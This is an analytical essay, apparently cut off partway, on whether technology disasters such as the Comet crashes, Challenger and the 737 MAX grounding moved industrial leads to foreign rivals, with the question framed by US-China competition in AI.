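# When a technology disaster in one country hands the lead to its rivals

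## What it means for a disaster to move an industrial lead

Writers on technology and policy often claim that a single bad accident can cost a country its lead in an industry and pass that lead to foreign rivals. They usually cite four cases. In 1954, two British de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, fell into the Mediterranean 88 days apart and killed 56 people, as the aviation writer Ken Ellis recounts, and American jets went on to take most of the market. In 1961, the West German drug company Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Critics blame the stricter drug laws that followed, above all in the United States, for slowing the companies subject to them. On April 26, 1986, explosions tore open a reactor at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl power plant in Ukraine, and reactor building slowed around the world.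 In March 2011, a tsunami set off meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and Japan, which had hoped to sell reactors abroad, shut down nearly all of its own for several years.

Each story, told this way, assumes that an accident caused a later change in who sells what. Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet*, a short aviation history, says the Comet's problems "meant it was the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8" that won most early jetliner orders, while de Havilland built only 114 Comets. The accident and the orders are documented, but the claim that one led to the other needs evidence. The four cases also don't clearly support the same conclusion. Russia, which inherited most of the Soviet reactor industry, had 20 reactors of its own design under construction in other countries in July 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Russia*, a country profile from the industry's trade body.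 If Moscow lost a lead in reactor exports because of Chernobyl, the loss wasn't permanent.

The question has come up again over artificial intelligence because a handful of companies in two rival countries, the United States and China, build the most capable systems, so there is an obvious candidate to collect whatever one side loses. Janet Egan and Cole Salvador warned in March 2025, in Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, that a slowdown after a serious AI accident could let China "leapfrog" the United States. The accident could also happen on the other side: Chinese researchers and officials acknowledge the risks too, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

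### Fixing the terms

To keep the terms apart, suppose two harbour towns on the same coast, one in the north and one in the south, both depend largely on visitors who come to eat mussels.

A country's *lead* in an industry can be measured in at least two ways, by its share of sales and by how far its products are ahead of its rivals' in quality. A country can lead in quality without leading in sales, and Britain was in roughly that position with aircraft after the Second World War. Smithsonian Magazine's account of the Comet, a British jet airliner, describes planners who hoped to use Britain's lead in jet engines to build an airliner that could break America's "choke hold" on airliner sales. The Comet crashes of 1954 could therefore take away Britain's head start with the best product, but not a dominant share of sales, which it did not have.

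Which country leads in reactors can also depend on whether one counts exports or all construction. *Russia and China dominate global nuclear power construction* (Aris, 2026) reports that Moscow or Beijing led or financed more than 57 of the 63 reactors on which construction began in the past decade. That total includes the many reactors the two countries build for themselves, so it can't be compared directly with the 20 Russian reactors under construction abroad.

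A *transfer of the lead* is a lasting rise in rivals' position that would not have happened without the accident. Suppose a bad batch of mussels poisons forty visitors in the northern town, and the southern town fills up that summer. The lead has moved if the southern town still has the northern town's visitors ten years later and would not have won them otherwise, but not if it empties out again the next summer.

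*Diversion* occurs when customers leave the maker that had the accident for a rival selling the same kind of product. The visitors still want mussels, so they drive south. *Contagion* is a loss to makers that had no accident, because customers, voters or regulators now distrust either the whole technology or everything from that country. Visitors may give up mussels, which hurts the southern town too, or they may avoid everything in the northern town, including a bakery that had no part in the accident. Distrust of the technology makes a transfer of the lead less likely because it also hurts foreign rivals, while distrust of the country makes a transfer more likely because it leaves those rivals unharmed.

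Economists have looked for both effects in stock prices. Brown, Corbet and colleagues, in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, studied 60 accidents at American chemical companies between 2000 and 2013. They call diversion the "switch" effect, a term from earlier work on airline crashes. Competitors' shares rose slightly after accidents that killed or injured fewer than ten people and fell after larger ones, though only a dozen of the accidents were that large.

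Diversion and contagion can also affect the same company at once. INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned 'Made in Germany' Into a Liability* estimates that after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to cheating on emissions tests, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart gained many of its American customers but lost even more sales because buyers had begun to distrust German cars. Volkswagen's customers went disproportionately to other German makers, whose cars were the closest substitutes. A company can therefore lose many customers to its competitors while its country loses far fewer.

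A company that expects diversion has something to gain from a rival's accident, while one that expects contagion has a reason to prevent it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

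*Spare capacity* is a rival's ability to serve new customers soon. If the southern town's thirty tables are already full every night, the northern town's visitors can't eat there, and diversion stays small.

A *home market* consists of domestic orders that keep a maker's factories, staff and designs in use between export sales, much as the townspeople who eat mussels all winter keep the cooks employed until the visitors come back.

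The *counterfactual* is what would probably have happened without the accident. If a new motorway was about to reach the southern town that summer, many of the visitors would have gone there anyway, so the poisoning caused only part of the shift.

### How an accident could move a lead

There are five channels through which an accident might do this. More than one can operate in the same case.

1. *Time lost while a product is withdrawn.* Investigators look for the fault and engineers redesign the product, and all the while the rivals keep working. Key.Aero puts the Comet's grounding at four years. How much a delay like that costs depends on the size of the head start: a maker ten years ahead can absorb it, and a maker three years ahead comes back to find itself behind.
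2. *Customers who switch.* This is diversion in its plainest form, and it should last longest where a purchase ties the buyer to the seller. An airline that buys a rival's aircraft trains its pilots and mechanics on them and fills its stores with their spare parts. It will need a strong reason to go back.
3. *New rules.* Governments demand more testing after a disaster, which costs money and delays products. If the rules bind only one country's makers, rivals elsewhere gain time. But safety rules usually bind everyone who wants to sell in that country, foreigners included, and a company that has learned to satisfy the strictest regulator may find other markets easier to enter. Which of these effects is larger isn't something one can settle by reasoning about it.
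4. *Fear that spreads abroad.* The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima fed successful anti-nuclear movements well beyond the countries where they happened, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Fear of this sort moves a lead only if it does more damage in some countries than in others. It may well do so: Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, traces the worldwide slowdown mainly to longer construction delays in democracies, which would leave governments that answer less to voters freer to go on building.
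5. *Loss of the home market.* Voters or regulators at home stop new orders, and the makers lose the work that kept their skills and supply chains alive. Foreign customers may have no quarrel with the product at all and still find, some years later, that the seller has trouble delivering it.

Withdrawal, switching and the loss of home orders mostly hurt the country that had the accident. New rules and fear can do their damage anywhere, including in countries whose own makers have a clean record. I take this to be the main reason

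 why accidents that look alike can end so differently.

A technology disaster can broadly end in four ways. Rivals may gain, as in the usual account of the Comet airliner. The whole industry may shrink and everyone lose, which is closer to what happened to reactor building in the years after Chernobyl. The country that had the accident may recover, as Russia's reactor exporters eventually did. Or the country with the strictest response may come out ahead, and the American drug industry after thalidomide is a possible example.

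The outcomes "rivals gain" and "everyone loses" can overlap, partly because market share is a ratio. Suppose country A sells 60 machines a year and country B sells 40. After an accident in A, A sells 20 and B sells 30. B's share has risen from 40 to 60 percent, so by that measure the lead has moved. But B sells a quarter fewer machines than before, and the industry is half its former size.

Whether a disaster has moved an industrial lead also depends on when the lead is measured. Soviet reactor building stalled in the late 1980s, and an observer in 1990 would have had little reason to predict Russia's current order book.

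### Telling a transfer from a coincidence

Four questions help to separate an accident's effect from causes that were already at work, and they apply to every case.

*Was the rival's challenge under way before the accident?* Boeing launched its jet prototype project in 1952, and the aircraft first flew in July 1954, about three months after that year's second Comet crash. The crashes therefore can't explain why Boeing built a jet, but they may explain some of its sales. How many depends on the orders the Comet would have won against Boeing's jet if it hadn't crashed. Sometimes an accident only brings forward a change that was coming anyway. The rival then gains some years, which can be worth a lot of money, but that isn't a transfer as defined above.

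A manufacturer with a waiting list several years long can take few customers from a competitor after a disaster. Buyers who switch join the end of the queue, and the original product may be back on sale before they reach the front. The manufacturer might instead raise its prices, which would increase its profits without increasing its market share.

Stock prices are a poor guide to whether the loss lasted. In the chemical accidents that Brown and colleagues studied, the fall in the affected companies' shares tended to fade within about 35 to 45 days, whereas an industrial lead takes years to build or lose. Evidence over longer periods exists for some industries. In November 2026, fifteen years after Fukushima, the news site Nippon.com published *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India*. But many other things happen over fifteen years, and any of them might explain the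 result.

Fuel prices, interest rates, wars and elections can also affect an industry in the years after an accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident "just one factor" in the industry's difficulties. Some of the other causes are hard to separate from the accident even in principle. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that after Chernobyl, campaign donations from fossil fuel groups in the United States increased and became strongly associated with votes in Congress against nuclear power. Those groups had commercial reasons to oppose nuclear power before 1986. If the accident gave them an opportunity they would not otherwise have had, it was one of the causes of what followed.

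## Time lost while a product is grounded: the Comet

De Havilland started designing the Comet in September 1946. It had built only military aircraft during the war, and because its own engine subsidiary could supply jets, its managers decided not to return to civil work with another propeller airliner. The state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) contracted to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew. On May 2, 1952, a BOAC Comet left London for Johannesburg with 36 passengers on the world's first scheduled jet passenger service. No American jetliner carried paying passengers until October 1958, so de Havilland had a head start of about six years, but it lost nearly all of that time because of the accidents.

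### From the first losses to the Comet 4

Several early Comet accidents did not suggest a problem with the cabin. In October 1952 one ran off the runway at Rome and everyone survived. In March 1953 another crashed on take-off at Karachi, killing all on board, and de Havilland changed the front edge of the wing, according to Smithsonian magazine. A third broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta on May 2, 1953, with 43 people aboard. An Indian court blamed the storm's gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in them, and that is still the official cause.

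The two crashes in 1954 were harder to explain. After the first, near Elba on January 10, BOAC stopped its Comet services and formed a committee of engineers from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that set Britain's airworthiness rules. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause but couldn't prove it, so de Havilland modified every part that anyone could imagine failing. Passenger flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, at about the same height and about as long after leaving Rome as the first. On April 12 the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

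The committee had passed over the cabin because of a test that the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) showed to be misleading. Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under a repeated load, even one far too small to break the metal in one go. An airliner's cabin takes such a load on every flight, as the crew pressurises it on the way up and releases the pressure on the way down. In 1953 de Havilland put a nose section of the Comet through about 18,000 of these cycles before it cracked, against a planned life of 10,000 flights. But the company had earlier taken the same section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points, which lowered the stress there in every later cycle, so the test section resisted fatigue far better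 than any Comet in service.

Sir Arnold Hall, director of the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, ordered a test on a whole cabin. His engineers put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate repeated flights. They used water because a cabin filled with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The cabin failed after the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, 3,060 in all. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Hall's staff expected that much variation among structures built to the same drawings.

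The Elba aircraft split first beside an opening in the cabin roof for a radio aerial, probably at a bolt hole, and the aircraft in the tank split at an escape hatch. Popular accounts, including UNC Charlotte's case study for engineers, blame square windows, but Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that the failure did not start at the passenger windows. The popular accounts are wrong more about the location than the mechanism, since squarish corners did raise the stress around all these openings.

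The court of inquiry did not blame de Havilland, which had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. The company had designed the cabin for 2.5 times its working pressure, when the rules required only twice. The Comet flew twice as high as earlier airliners, with about 50% more pressure in the cabin. A maker years ahead of its rivals will sometimes meet a danger before anyone knows how to test for it, and this seems to have happened with the Comet.

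In February 1955 the minister responsible told Parliament that the Comet 1 could not return to airline use without "extensive and costly modifications" (Hansard, 1955). BOAC then had twelve Comet 2s and five of the larger Comet 3s on order. The Comet 2 went into military service only, and de Havilland built a single Comet 3, which it used for development. The Comet 4, based on the Comet 3, flew the first transatlantic jet service on October 4, 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed on October 26.

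Much of the four-year delay seems to have come from the decision to wait for a bigger model, which de Havilland would have wanted to build anyway, instead of patching the Comet 1. Hall told the inquiry that the aircraft needed only thicker skin and some strengthening of the fuselage and wings, according to *“Slight” Changes Needed*, a newspaper report from November 1954.

### What Boeing had already started

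Boeing was an unlikely winner. It had sold only 55 of its last airliner, the propeller-driven Stratocruiser, and lost money on it. It had spent years trying to get the American government to pay for a jet airliner. In May 1952, the month the Comet entered service, Boeing's president, William Allen, persuaded his directors to spend $15 million on a prototype that could become either an airliner or a military tanker, a sum that later rose to $16 million, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dash 80*. Boeing announced the project that summer. The prototype left the factory on May 14, 1954, five weeks after the Naples crash and long after its design was settled.

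The Comet may still have influenced Boeing's decision. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, leaves open whether Boeing learned the value of jets from its own bombers or from the Comet's performance. If it was the Comet, de Havilland's success helped bring Boeing into the market well before the Comet's failures did.

The money was less of a gamble than it sounds. According to Boeing's *Dash 80 in Flight*, the $16 million came to two-thirds of the company's net profits since the war. But Congress had imposed a heavy tax on profits above their level in the late 1940s, and *The Jet Makers* puts Boeing's effective rate at 82 percent. A dollar that Boeing spent on development, and so kept out of its taxable profit, therefore cost the company about 18 cents. The same dollar would have cost Douglas 32 cents and Lockheed 52. (A tax court ruled in 1962 that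 Boeing had not been entitled to do this, by which time it could easily pay.)

Military work helped Boeing in two other ways. The company had designed two large jet bombers, the B-47 and the B-52, and the prototype used the same type of engine as the B-52. The tanker helped even more. The Air Force had declined to share the cost of developing one and chose Lockheed's proposal in a 1954 design competition, but it ordered tankers from Boeing too because Boeing had already built an aircraft. In 1955 Allen persuaded the Air Force secretary to let the company build the tanker and the 707 on the same production line. Boeing found and fixed most of its early production faults at the government's expense. Even so, the 707 did not break even until 1964, according to *The Jet Makers*. De Havilland also had government backing, but no order on that scale to carry it through the years when it couldn't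 sell Comets.

### How the aircraft compared

The Comet 1 had a range of about 1,500 miles, and its first flight to Johannesburg made five stops. New Atlas' *The Comet, the 707, and the disaster that shaped the Jet Age* reports that it cruised at 460 miles an hour and could make a profit with only 43 percent of its seats filled. The Comet 4 carried between 56 and 81 passengers, depending on the layout, and could cross the Atlantic. According to Boeing, the first production 707 carried up to 181, had a range of 3,000 miles and cruised at 600 miles an hour. The Douglas DC-8 looked almost identical to the 707 and flew about 20 miles an hour slower.

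By 1958, de Havilland had more or less solved the Comet's range problem, but the 707 had more than twice as many seats as the largest Comet 4.

Running costs are harder to compare, but size matters here too. The Comet 1 that crashed off Elba had a crew of six for 29 passengers, and a small aircraft has few tickets over which to spread the costs of crew, landing fees and maintenance. In 1954 Boeing estimated that a 707 would do three times the work of a DC-6, a Douglas propeller airliner, at twice the operating cost, or two-thirds of the DC-6's cost per passenger-mile. In service the 707 did five times the work. If Boeing's estimate of the operating cost held, the 707's cost per passenger-mile was two-fifths of the DC-6's.

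The 707 and the DC-8 far outsold the Comet. Of the 114 Comets built, 77 were Comet 4s. Boeing delivered 856 of its 707s, 725 of them for commercial use, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s.

### Did the crashes decide it?

Accounts such as those from Key.Aero and New Atlas hold that the Comet disasters handed the lead to Britain's rivals by costing de Havilland four years and the public's confidence. Evidence suggests the Comet's prospects were good before 1954. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that airlines around the world had queued up for a version with more efficient Rolls-Royce engines. Pan American, the leading American international airline, had ordered three Comet 3s. Duncan Sandys, the British supply minister, wrote to Winston Churchill that Britain's future as a great nation might depend to no small extent on such sales.

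Another reading is that the Comet was too small and the 707 would have won anyway. One contributor to an enthusiasts' forum, in *Early British jet transports*, argues that British makers knew as well as Boeing did that a successful jetliner had to be bigger, faster and longer-ranged than the Comet. A hobbyist's post is weak evidence on its own, but *The Jet Makers* supports a similar conclusion from the American side. It gives four reasons for Boeing's success, and the Comet crashes are not among them. The reasons are Allen's financing, Boeing's experience with bombers, an aggressive sales campaign, and Douglas and Lockheed's mistaken belief that there would be another generation of propeller aircraft.

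BOAC's purchases seem to me the strongest evidence for this second reading. The airline belonged to the British state and was the Comet's first customer. It bought the Comet 4 after the inquiry had found the fault, but it also bought the 707. Boeing had expected resentment, so it made sure to sell to Australia and India first. If the airline with the most reason to stay loyal to the Comet also wanted the larger American aircraft, fear of another crash can't have been the main influence on customers' choices.

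Boeing's challenge was clearly under way before the accidents, so the first of the four questions for separating an accident's effect from its background weakens the case that the crashes lost the Comet its lead. The second question is about spare capacity. In April 1954 no Western rival had a jetliner to sell, whereas Airbus already sold a close substitute when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. Airlines that gave up on the Comet had to go on buying propeller aircraft, and Douglas took 200 orders for them in the first half of 1955 alone. Pan American ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s in October 1955, a year and a half after the grounding. Few customers therefore moved straight from the Comet to a rival jet, but the rivals used the time to catch up.

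The evidence on whether the loss lasted is mixed. American makers dominated large jets for decades. But Britain's Vickers Viscount, a smaller airliner with propellers driven by jet engines, sold 438 and won a strong foothold in the American domestic market, so distrust of the Comet did not spread to British aircraft in general. Britain's share of the world aerospace market even rose, from 10.2 percent in 1964 to 14.5 percent in 1970, according to *The Jet Makers*. But de Havilland had no second jet to fall back on. British industry put its hopes in more propeller aircraft, including the Bristol Britannia, which sold only 80 because it arrived just as passengers were starting to prefer jets. This was an indirect loss from the crashes and could well be among the larger ones.

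The biggest other causes were the tanker orders and the tax rules. Geography also helped American makers, because a large, prosperous population in cities far apart gave them a home market that no British company had.

A pioneer can also lose its lead without a disaster. Boeing produced the first modern airliner, the 247, and Douglas overtook it with the DC-3. Boeing then built the first American four-engined airliner, and Douglas overtook that with the DC-4. Both times, Douglas let Boeing go first and improved on what it had done. The company's founder, Donald Douglas, said that "the race is not always to the swiftest nor the first to start" to justify his late start on jets.

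Because of the crashes, de Havilland probably lost the years it would have had to itself and the sales it would have made in them, but the crashes are a poor explanation for most of the 707's sales after 1958. The Viscount offers a rough comparison. It was the best-selling British airliner of the period and had no comparable disaster, yet it sold about half as many as the 707. If the Comet had done as well, Britain would have had a much better decade, and Boeing would very likely still have led. This comparison leaves out what de Havilland might have done with the money. With four more years of sales, the company could perhaps have paid for a larger jet by 1960, though nobody can say whether it would have.

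### What rivals learned for free

According to Aerossurance, the British government sold the court's report to the public for eight shillings, and de Havilland described the design lessons in its own magazine and discussed them with foreign organisations. Competitors therefore got the results of the largest accident investigation yet undertaken without paying for it or losing the aircraft and lives that led to it. New Atlas goes further and argues that the Comet made the 707 possible.

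Engineers of the time had two ways of guarding against fatigue. De Havilland used a "safe-life" design, in which the maker estimates how many flights a part will survive and repairs or replaces it before then. Boeing used a "fail-safe" design, in which neighbouring parts take up the load when one part cracks and the structure stops the crack from spreading. This adds weight and complexity, but it still works if the maker has misjudged the life of the part, as de Havilland did. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes fail-safe as the approach of Boeing and other makers in that era, while Aerossurance presents it as something that designs after the Comet adopted. Perhaps both are partly right, since engineers already had the idea, and Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) list the Comet among the failures that made the industry generally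 aware of why it mattered.

Boeing changed how it sold the 707. The Comet crashes had put people off jets in general, including those Boeing had yet to build, so the company advertised comfort and safety. It also showed airlines a film called "Operation Guillotine". In it, two metal blades pierced a conventional pressurised fuselage, which disintegrated. Five blades then pierced a 707 fuselage, and only wisps of air came out.

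Douglas gained mainly from timing. It was considering a jet around 1951, according to AirlineRatings' *History Of The Magnificent DC-8*, but did not commit to the DC-8 until mid-1955, months after the court's report came out, so its engineers could read about the Comet's cabin before they settled their own. But waiting also meant that Boeing could promise earlier delivery, and Douglas had still not recovered the DC-8's development costs when it failed as an independent company in 1966.

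From July 1956, British rules also required makers to test a complete pressure cabin for fatigue, using one that had never been through a strength test. De Havilland had been misled by fatigue-testing a cabin that had already been through one. When the minister reported to Parliament in 1955, a member asked whether Britain would require the same tank tests of foreign aircraft before buying them. The minister said that was a different question and invited him to ask it another day. At that point, British makers faced a new test that their foreign competitors might not have to pass.

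Rivals that learned from the Comet's failures could also easily apply only some of the lessons. Boeing's product history describes the 727, which first flew in 1963, as the first of its jetliners to undergo rigorous fatigue testing, so the 707 had entered service without it. In May 1977, metal fatigue caused a 707 flown by the British airline Dan-Air to lose its right tailplane while coming in to land.

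## Customers who move to a rival: Challenger and the 737 MAX

An accident can send customers to another supplier. There usually is one, although an airline that gave up on the Comet in 1954 had no other Western jet to buy. When supply stops, customers who can wait do so, and those with a deadline look for a substitute. An airline may have already sold its summer seats, for example, or a broadcaster's satellite may be wearing out. The rival's spare capacity limits how many can switch. Contracts and the cost of switching back then discourage them from returning. Satellite owners book launches years ahead, so a rival that signs up customers during a short interruption may keep them long after it ends.

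When the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 and Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded in 2019, customers each time had one obvious alternative, a European company. Arianespace gained a great deal from the Challenger disaster, but Airbus gained surprisingly little from the MAX grounding, at least while Boeing couldn't deliver the plane.

### One vehicle for every satellite

Until the end of the 1970s, almost anyone outside the communist countries who wanted to launch a satellite went to NASA, the American space agency. NASA bought a rocket from one of three American manufacturers and added a mark-up, as Garcia (1994) recounts in *Heaven or Hell*, a law review article on the launch industry. These rockets were expendable, meaning each flew once. NASA intended to replace them all with the reusable space shuttle, which began flying in 1981. It moved commercial satellites onto the shuttle while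 phasing out the older Delta and Atlas-Centaur rockets.

Congress passed a law in 1984 to encourage private companies to sell rocket launches, but few wanted to compete with their own government. *The Challenger Tragedy* (1986), an issue of a newsletter for space entrepreneurs that was openly hostile to NASA, estimated that the government subsidised each shuttle flight by about $200 million and reported that manufacturers had closed production lines and laid off staff. The U.S. Department of Transportation, which was responsible for promoting private launches, similarly concluded that the subsidised shuttle was a bigger obstacle to them than any regulation.

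Arianespace, which European governments and companies set up in 1980 to sell launches on the Ariane rocket, had orders for 41 launches by 1985, nearly half of them from outside Europe. It charged less than NASA, and the strong dollar of the mid-1980s widened the gap. In *International Competition for Commercial Satellite Launch Services*, Strand (March 1986) estimated that the United States and Arianespace shared a market of about $500 million a year almost equally. The United States had therefore gone from a near-monopoly to about half the market in six years, before any shuttle was lost.

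### 1986

Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, and NASA grounded the other three shuttles. At first the effect on customers was what one would expect. GTE, an American telephone company, and the British government both asked Arianespace to take satellites that they had meant to put on the shuttle, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West faces costly gap in satellite launch schedule*. Arianespace had room for some of them. A second launch pad had opened in French Guiana in March, which raised its capacity from five launches a year to about ten, as NZPA-Reuter's *Ariane failure set-back for West* reported. It had eight places free in 1987 and 1988, and it raised its prices by 20 percent. (The company blamed the exchange rate. The newsletter didn't believe it.)

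On May 31 the third stage of an Ariane failed to ignite, and controllers blew up the rocket with a satellite on board. A Titan rocket had exploded in April and a Delta had failed in early May, so for a time the West had no working launcher. Critics accused Arianespace of rushing to meet the demand created by the shuttle's absence, and the company that made its engines was struggling to keep pace, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's space agency assessing its own problems*. If the critics were right, Arianespace lost its spare capacity partly because it tried to use it. But three of Ariane's four failures up to then had involved the same third-stage engine, and at least two of those happened before the shuttle's absence created extra demand.

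Only three commercial communications satellites reached orbit in 1986, 15 fewer than the year before, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World space powers emerge from 1986 slump* (1987). On August 15 President Reagan announced that NASA would "no longer be in the business of launching private satellites" (Reagan Library, 1986). NASA's new schedule that October honoured 20 commercial and foreign contracts, and the owners of 24 other major payloads had to find a new launcher, according to Australian Aviation's *Grounding of Shuttle Fleet Has Major Implications for Launcher Market*.

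Ariane came out ahead of Delta, Atlas and Titan even though it returned to flight after them. Van Fenema (1999), in *The international trade in launch services*, a doctoral thesis in law, records that Delta and Atlas were flying again by the end of 1986 and a version of the Titan by February 1987. Ariane did not return until September 1987, more than 15 months after its failure. Yet in January 1987, while Ariane was still grounded, forecasters expected it to carry up to 75 percent of the West's commercial satellites over the next three years.

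The explanation seems to be that almost nobody could buy one of the American rockets. The government had already assigned most of the existing ones to its own payloads, and a new one took more than two years to build once the factory had restarted. NASA even took back eleven Deltas that it had agreed to let Transpace Carriers, a private company, sell. Arianespace couldn't launch anything in early 1987 either, but it had a working production line and could offer a credible date in 1988 or 1989, which was most of what customers needed because they order launches years ahead.

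### Where the overflow went

Arianespace's schedule was soon full until early 1991, and customers who could not get a place looked elsewhere. Some went to American manufacturers, which no longer had to compete with the shuttle after Reagan's decision. In September 1986 the aerospace company Martin Marietta announced that Federal Express had reserved a 1989 launch on its Titan 3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Private Launching Slated*. The American companies later told Congress that they had won foreign contracts only because Ariane was full. They were then seeking protection from Chinese competition, which gave them a reason to understate their own strength, but the timing is consistent with their claim. Schwartz (1991) of the Congressional Budget Office testified that by July 1991 American rockets had won about a third of the commercial launches scheduled into the mid-1990s.

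China also entered the commercial launch market, which Strand had thought unlikely. After the failures of 1986, the Australian satellite company Aussat found only one rocket that could launch one of its satellites on time, China's Long March 3. That satellite eventually flew on an Ariane, but Aussat and China kept talking. In 1988 Aussat chose Long March rockets for its next two satellites, which cut the cost of the whole system by about $80 million, or 20 percent. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong company one-third owned by a Chinese state firm, signed up for a Long March launch the same year. It complained that Arianespace couldn't commit to a schedule.

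The United States had some control over whether China could use its capacity, though, because Hughes, an American company, had built all three satellites and they needed American export licences. Hughes lobbied for the licences, while Martin Marietta and General Dynamics, which made the Atlas rocket, lobbied against them. Reagan sided with Hughes on condition that China accept rules on how it priced and sold launches. American officials expected the country's firms to build more than 60 percent of the West's communications satellites over the following five years, and those firms wanted as many rockets to choose from as possible. The United States led in both rockets and satellites, and protecting its rocket makers would have reduced its satellite makers' sales somewhat.

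### The accident and the decision to retire the rockets

The Christian Science Monitor's *Ariane Explosion Blows Up More Than a New Rocket*, written after the first Ariane 5 exploded in 1996, credits Challenger's failed seal with opening the way for Arianespace to become the world's largest commercial launcher. This overstates the accident's role, because a policy of retiring every alternative to the shuttle was already in place. One can try to imagine the accident without the policy, or the policy without the accident.

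If NASA had kept Delta and Atlas in full production, many of the satellites stranded by the loss of Challenger could have moved to another American rocket, and Arianespace would have gained far less. Delta and Atlas were both back in service about nine months before Ariane.

If NASA had retired the rockets and Challenger had flown safely, Arianespace would probably have kept gaining market share, but more slowly. NASA's plan to win up to 75 percent of the market depended on 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990, but the shuttle had flown only nine times in 1985, its busiest year. The United States would also have kept selling subsidised shuttle launches, which had kept private American rockets out of the market. Taking the accident into account, Strand forecast that Arianespace might reach two-thirds of the market over a decade, mainly because NASA would be offering fewer commercial launches.

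The business thus went abroad largely because of the retirement policy, and the accident caused so much of it to go at once. The accident also ended the policy. Probably nothing else would have taken the shuttle out of the commercial market so quickly, and if it had stayed, the Atlas and Delta would have had little chance of a commercial revival.

### How long Arianespace stayed ahead

In 1994 Garcia judged that American companies would probably never recover the ground they had lost. In 1998 American companies conducted 17 of the world's 36 commercial launches, or 47 percent, against 25 percent for Europe, 14 for Russia and 11 for China, according to the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation* (1999). Ten of the 17 American launches went to low orbit, mostly for new networks of small communications satellites such as Iridium, a market that didn't exist in 1986. Most of the satellites stranded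 in 1986 were bound for geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Arianespace carried 13 of the 22 commercial satellites that went there in 1998, about 59 percent, because one Ariane could carry two at a time. It had claimed 60 percent of the commercial market in 1996, according to FlightGlobal. So Europe still led the business that Challenger had disrupted twelve years earlier, and the American recovery in number of launches came mostly from the new low-orbit market. That recovery was also fragile, as forecasts of launch demand fell sharply from 1999, the Congressional Research Service's *Space Launch Vehicles* notes.

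The satellites contracted in the rush of 1986 and 1987 had all flown by the early 1990s, so those contracts can't explain why Arianespace's lead lasted so long. But steady orders let the company buy fifty rockets in one batch, which cut its costs by a fifth. This is probably the main way a few years of extra customers became a lasting advantage. Its other advantages had little to do with Challenger. Its launch site in French Guiana is close to the equator, which gives a rocket roughly 10 percent more lifting power, and European governments paid to develop the rockets and guaranteed finance for customers.

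Arianespace eventually lost its lead to a newcomer. Forrester (2017), in *SpaceX winning launch race*, gives SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, 20 percent of the commercial market in 2014 and Arianespace 45 percent. For 2017, SpaceX claimed 45 percent to Arianespace's 40. Russia's Proton rocket also had failures in those years, and Forrester was surprised that Arianespace hadn't picked up more of its customers. By then SpaceX had room for them too, and from 2015 it was landing its boosters, which it could then reuse.

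In 2025, 39 years after Challenger, the United States was far ahead in orbital launches. American companies made 193 of the world's 325, including 165 by SpaceX, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. Payload, a space news site, counted seven for Arianespace. In the second quarter of 2026 American companies made 47 of 81, by BryceTech's count (2026). These totals include government launches and SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so they can't be compared with the commercial shares above. Much of the demand was never open to foreign bidders, since governments often insist on national rockets, as the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) points out.

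### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the American regulator followed two days later. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and Chinese airlines didn't fly passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

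Airbus sold a close substitute for the 737 MAX, the A320neo, and was ahead in this class before either crash, with roughly 6,500 orders for the A320neo family to about 5,000 for the MAX. The table gives the two companies' own counts for aircraft of all sizes. The backlog is the number of aircraft ordered but not yet delivered.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing backlog, year end | Airbus backlog, year end |
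|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | about 5,900 | 7,577 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | about 5,400 | 7,482 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | over 4,000 | 7,184 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | about 5,500 | 8,658 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | about 6,100 | 8,754 |

Airbus's share of the two companies' deliveries rose from half in 2018 to 69 percent in 2019, almost entirely because Boeing delivered fewer aircraft. Boeing's 737 deliveries fell by 453, from 580 to 127, while Airbus's deliveries of the A320 family rose by only 16, from 626 to 642.

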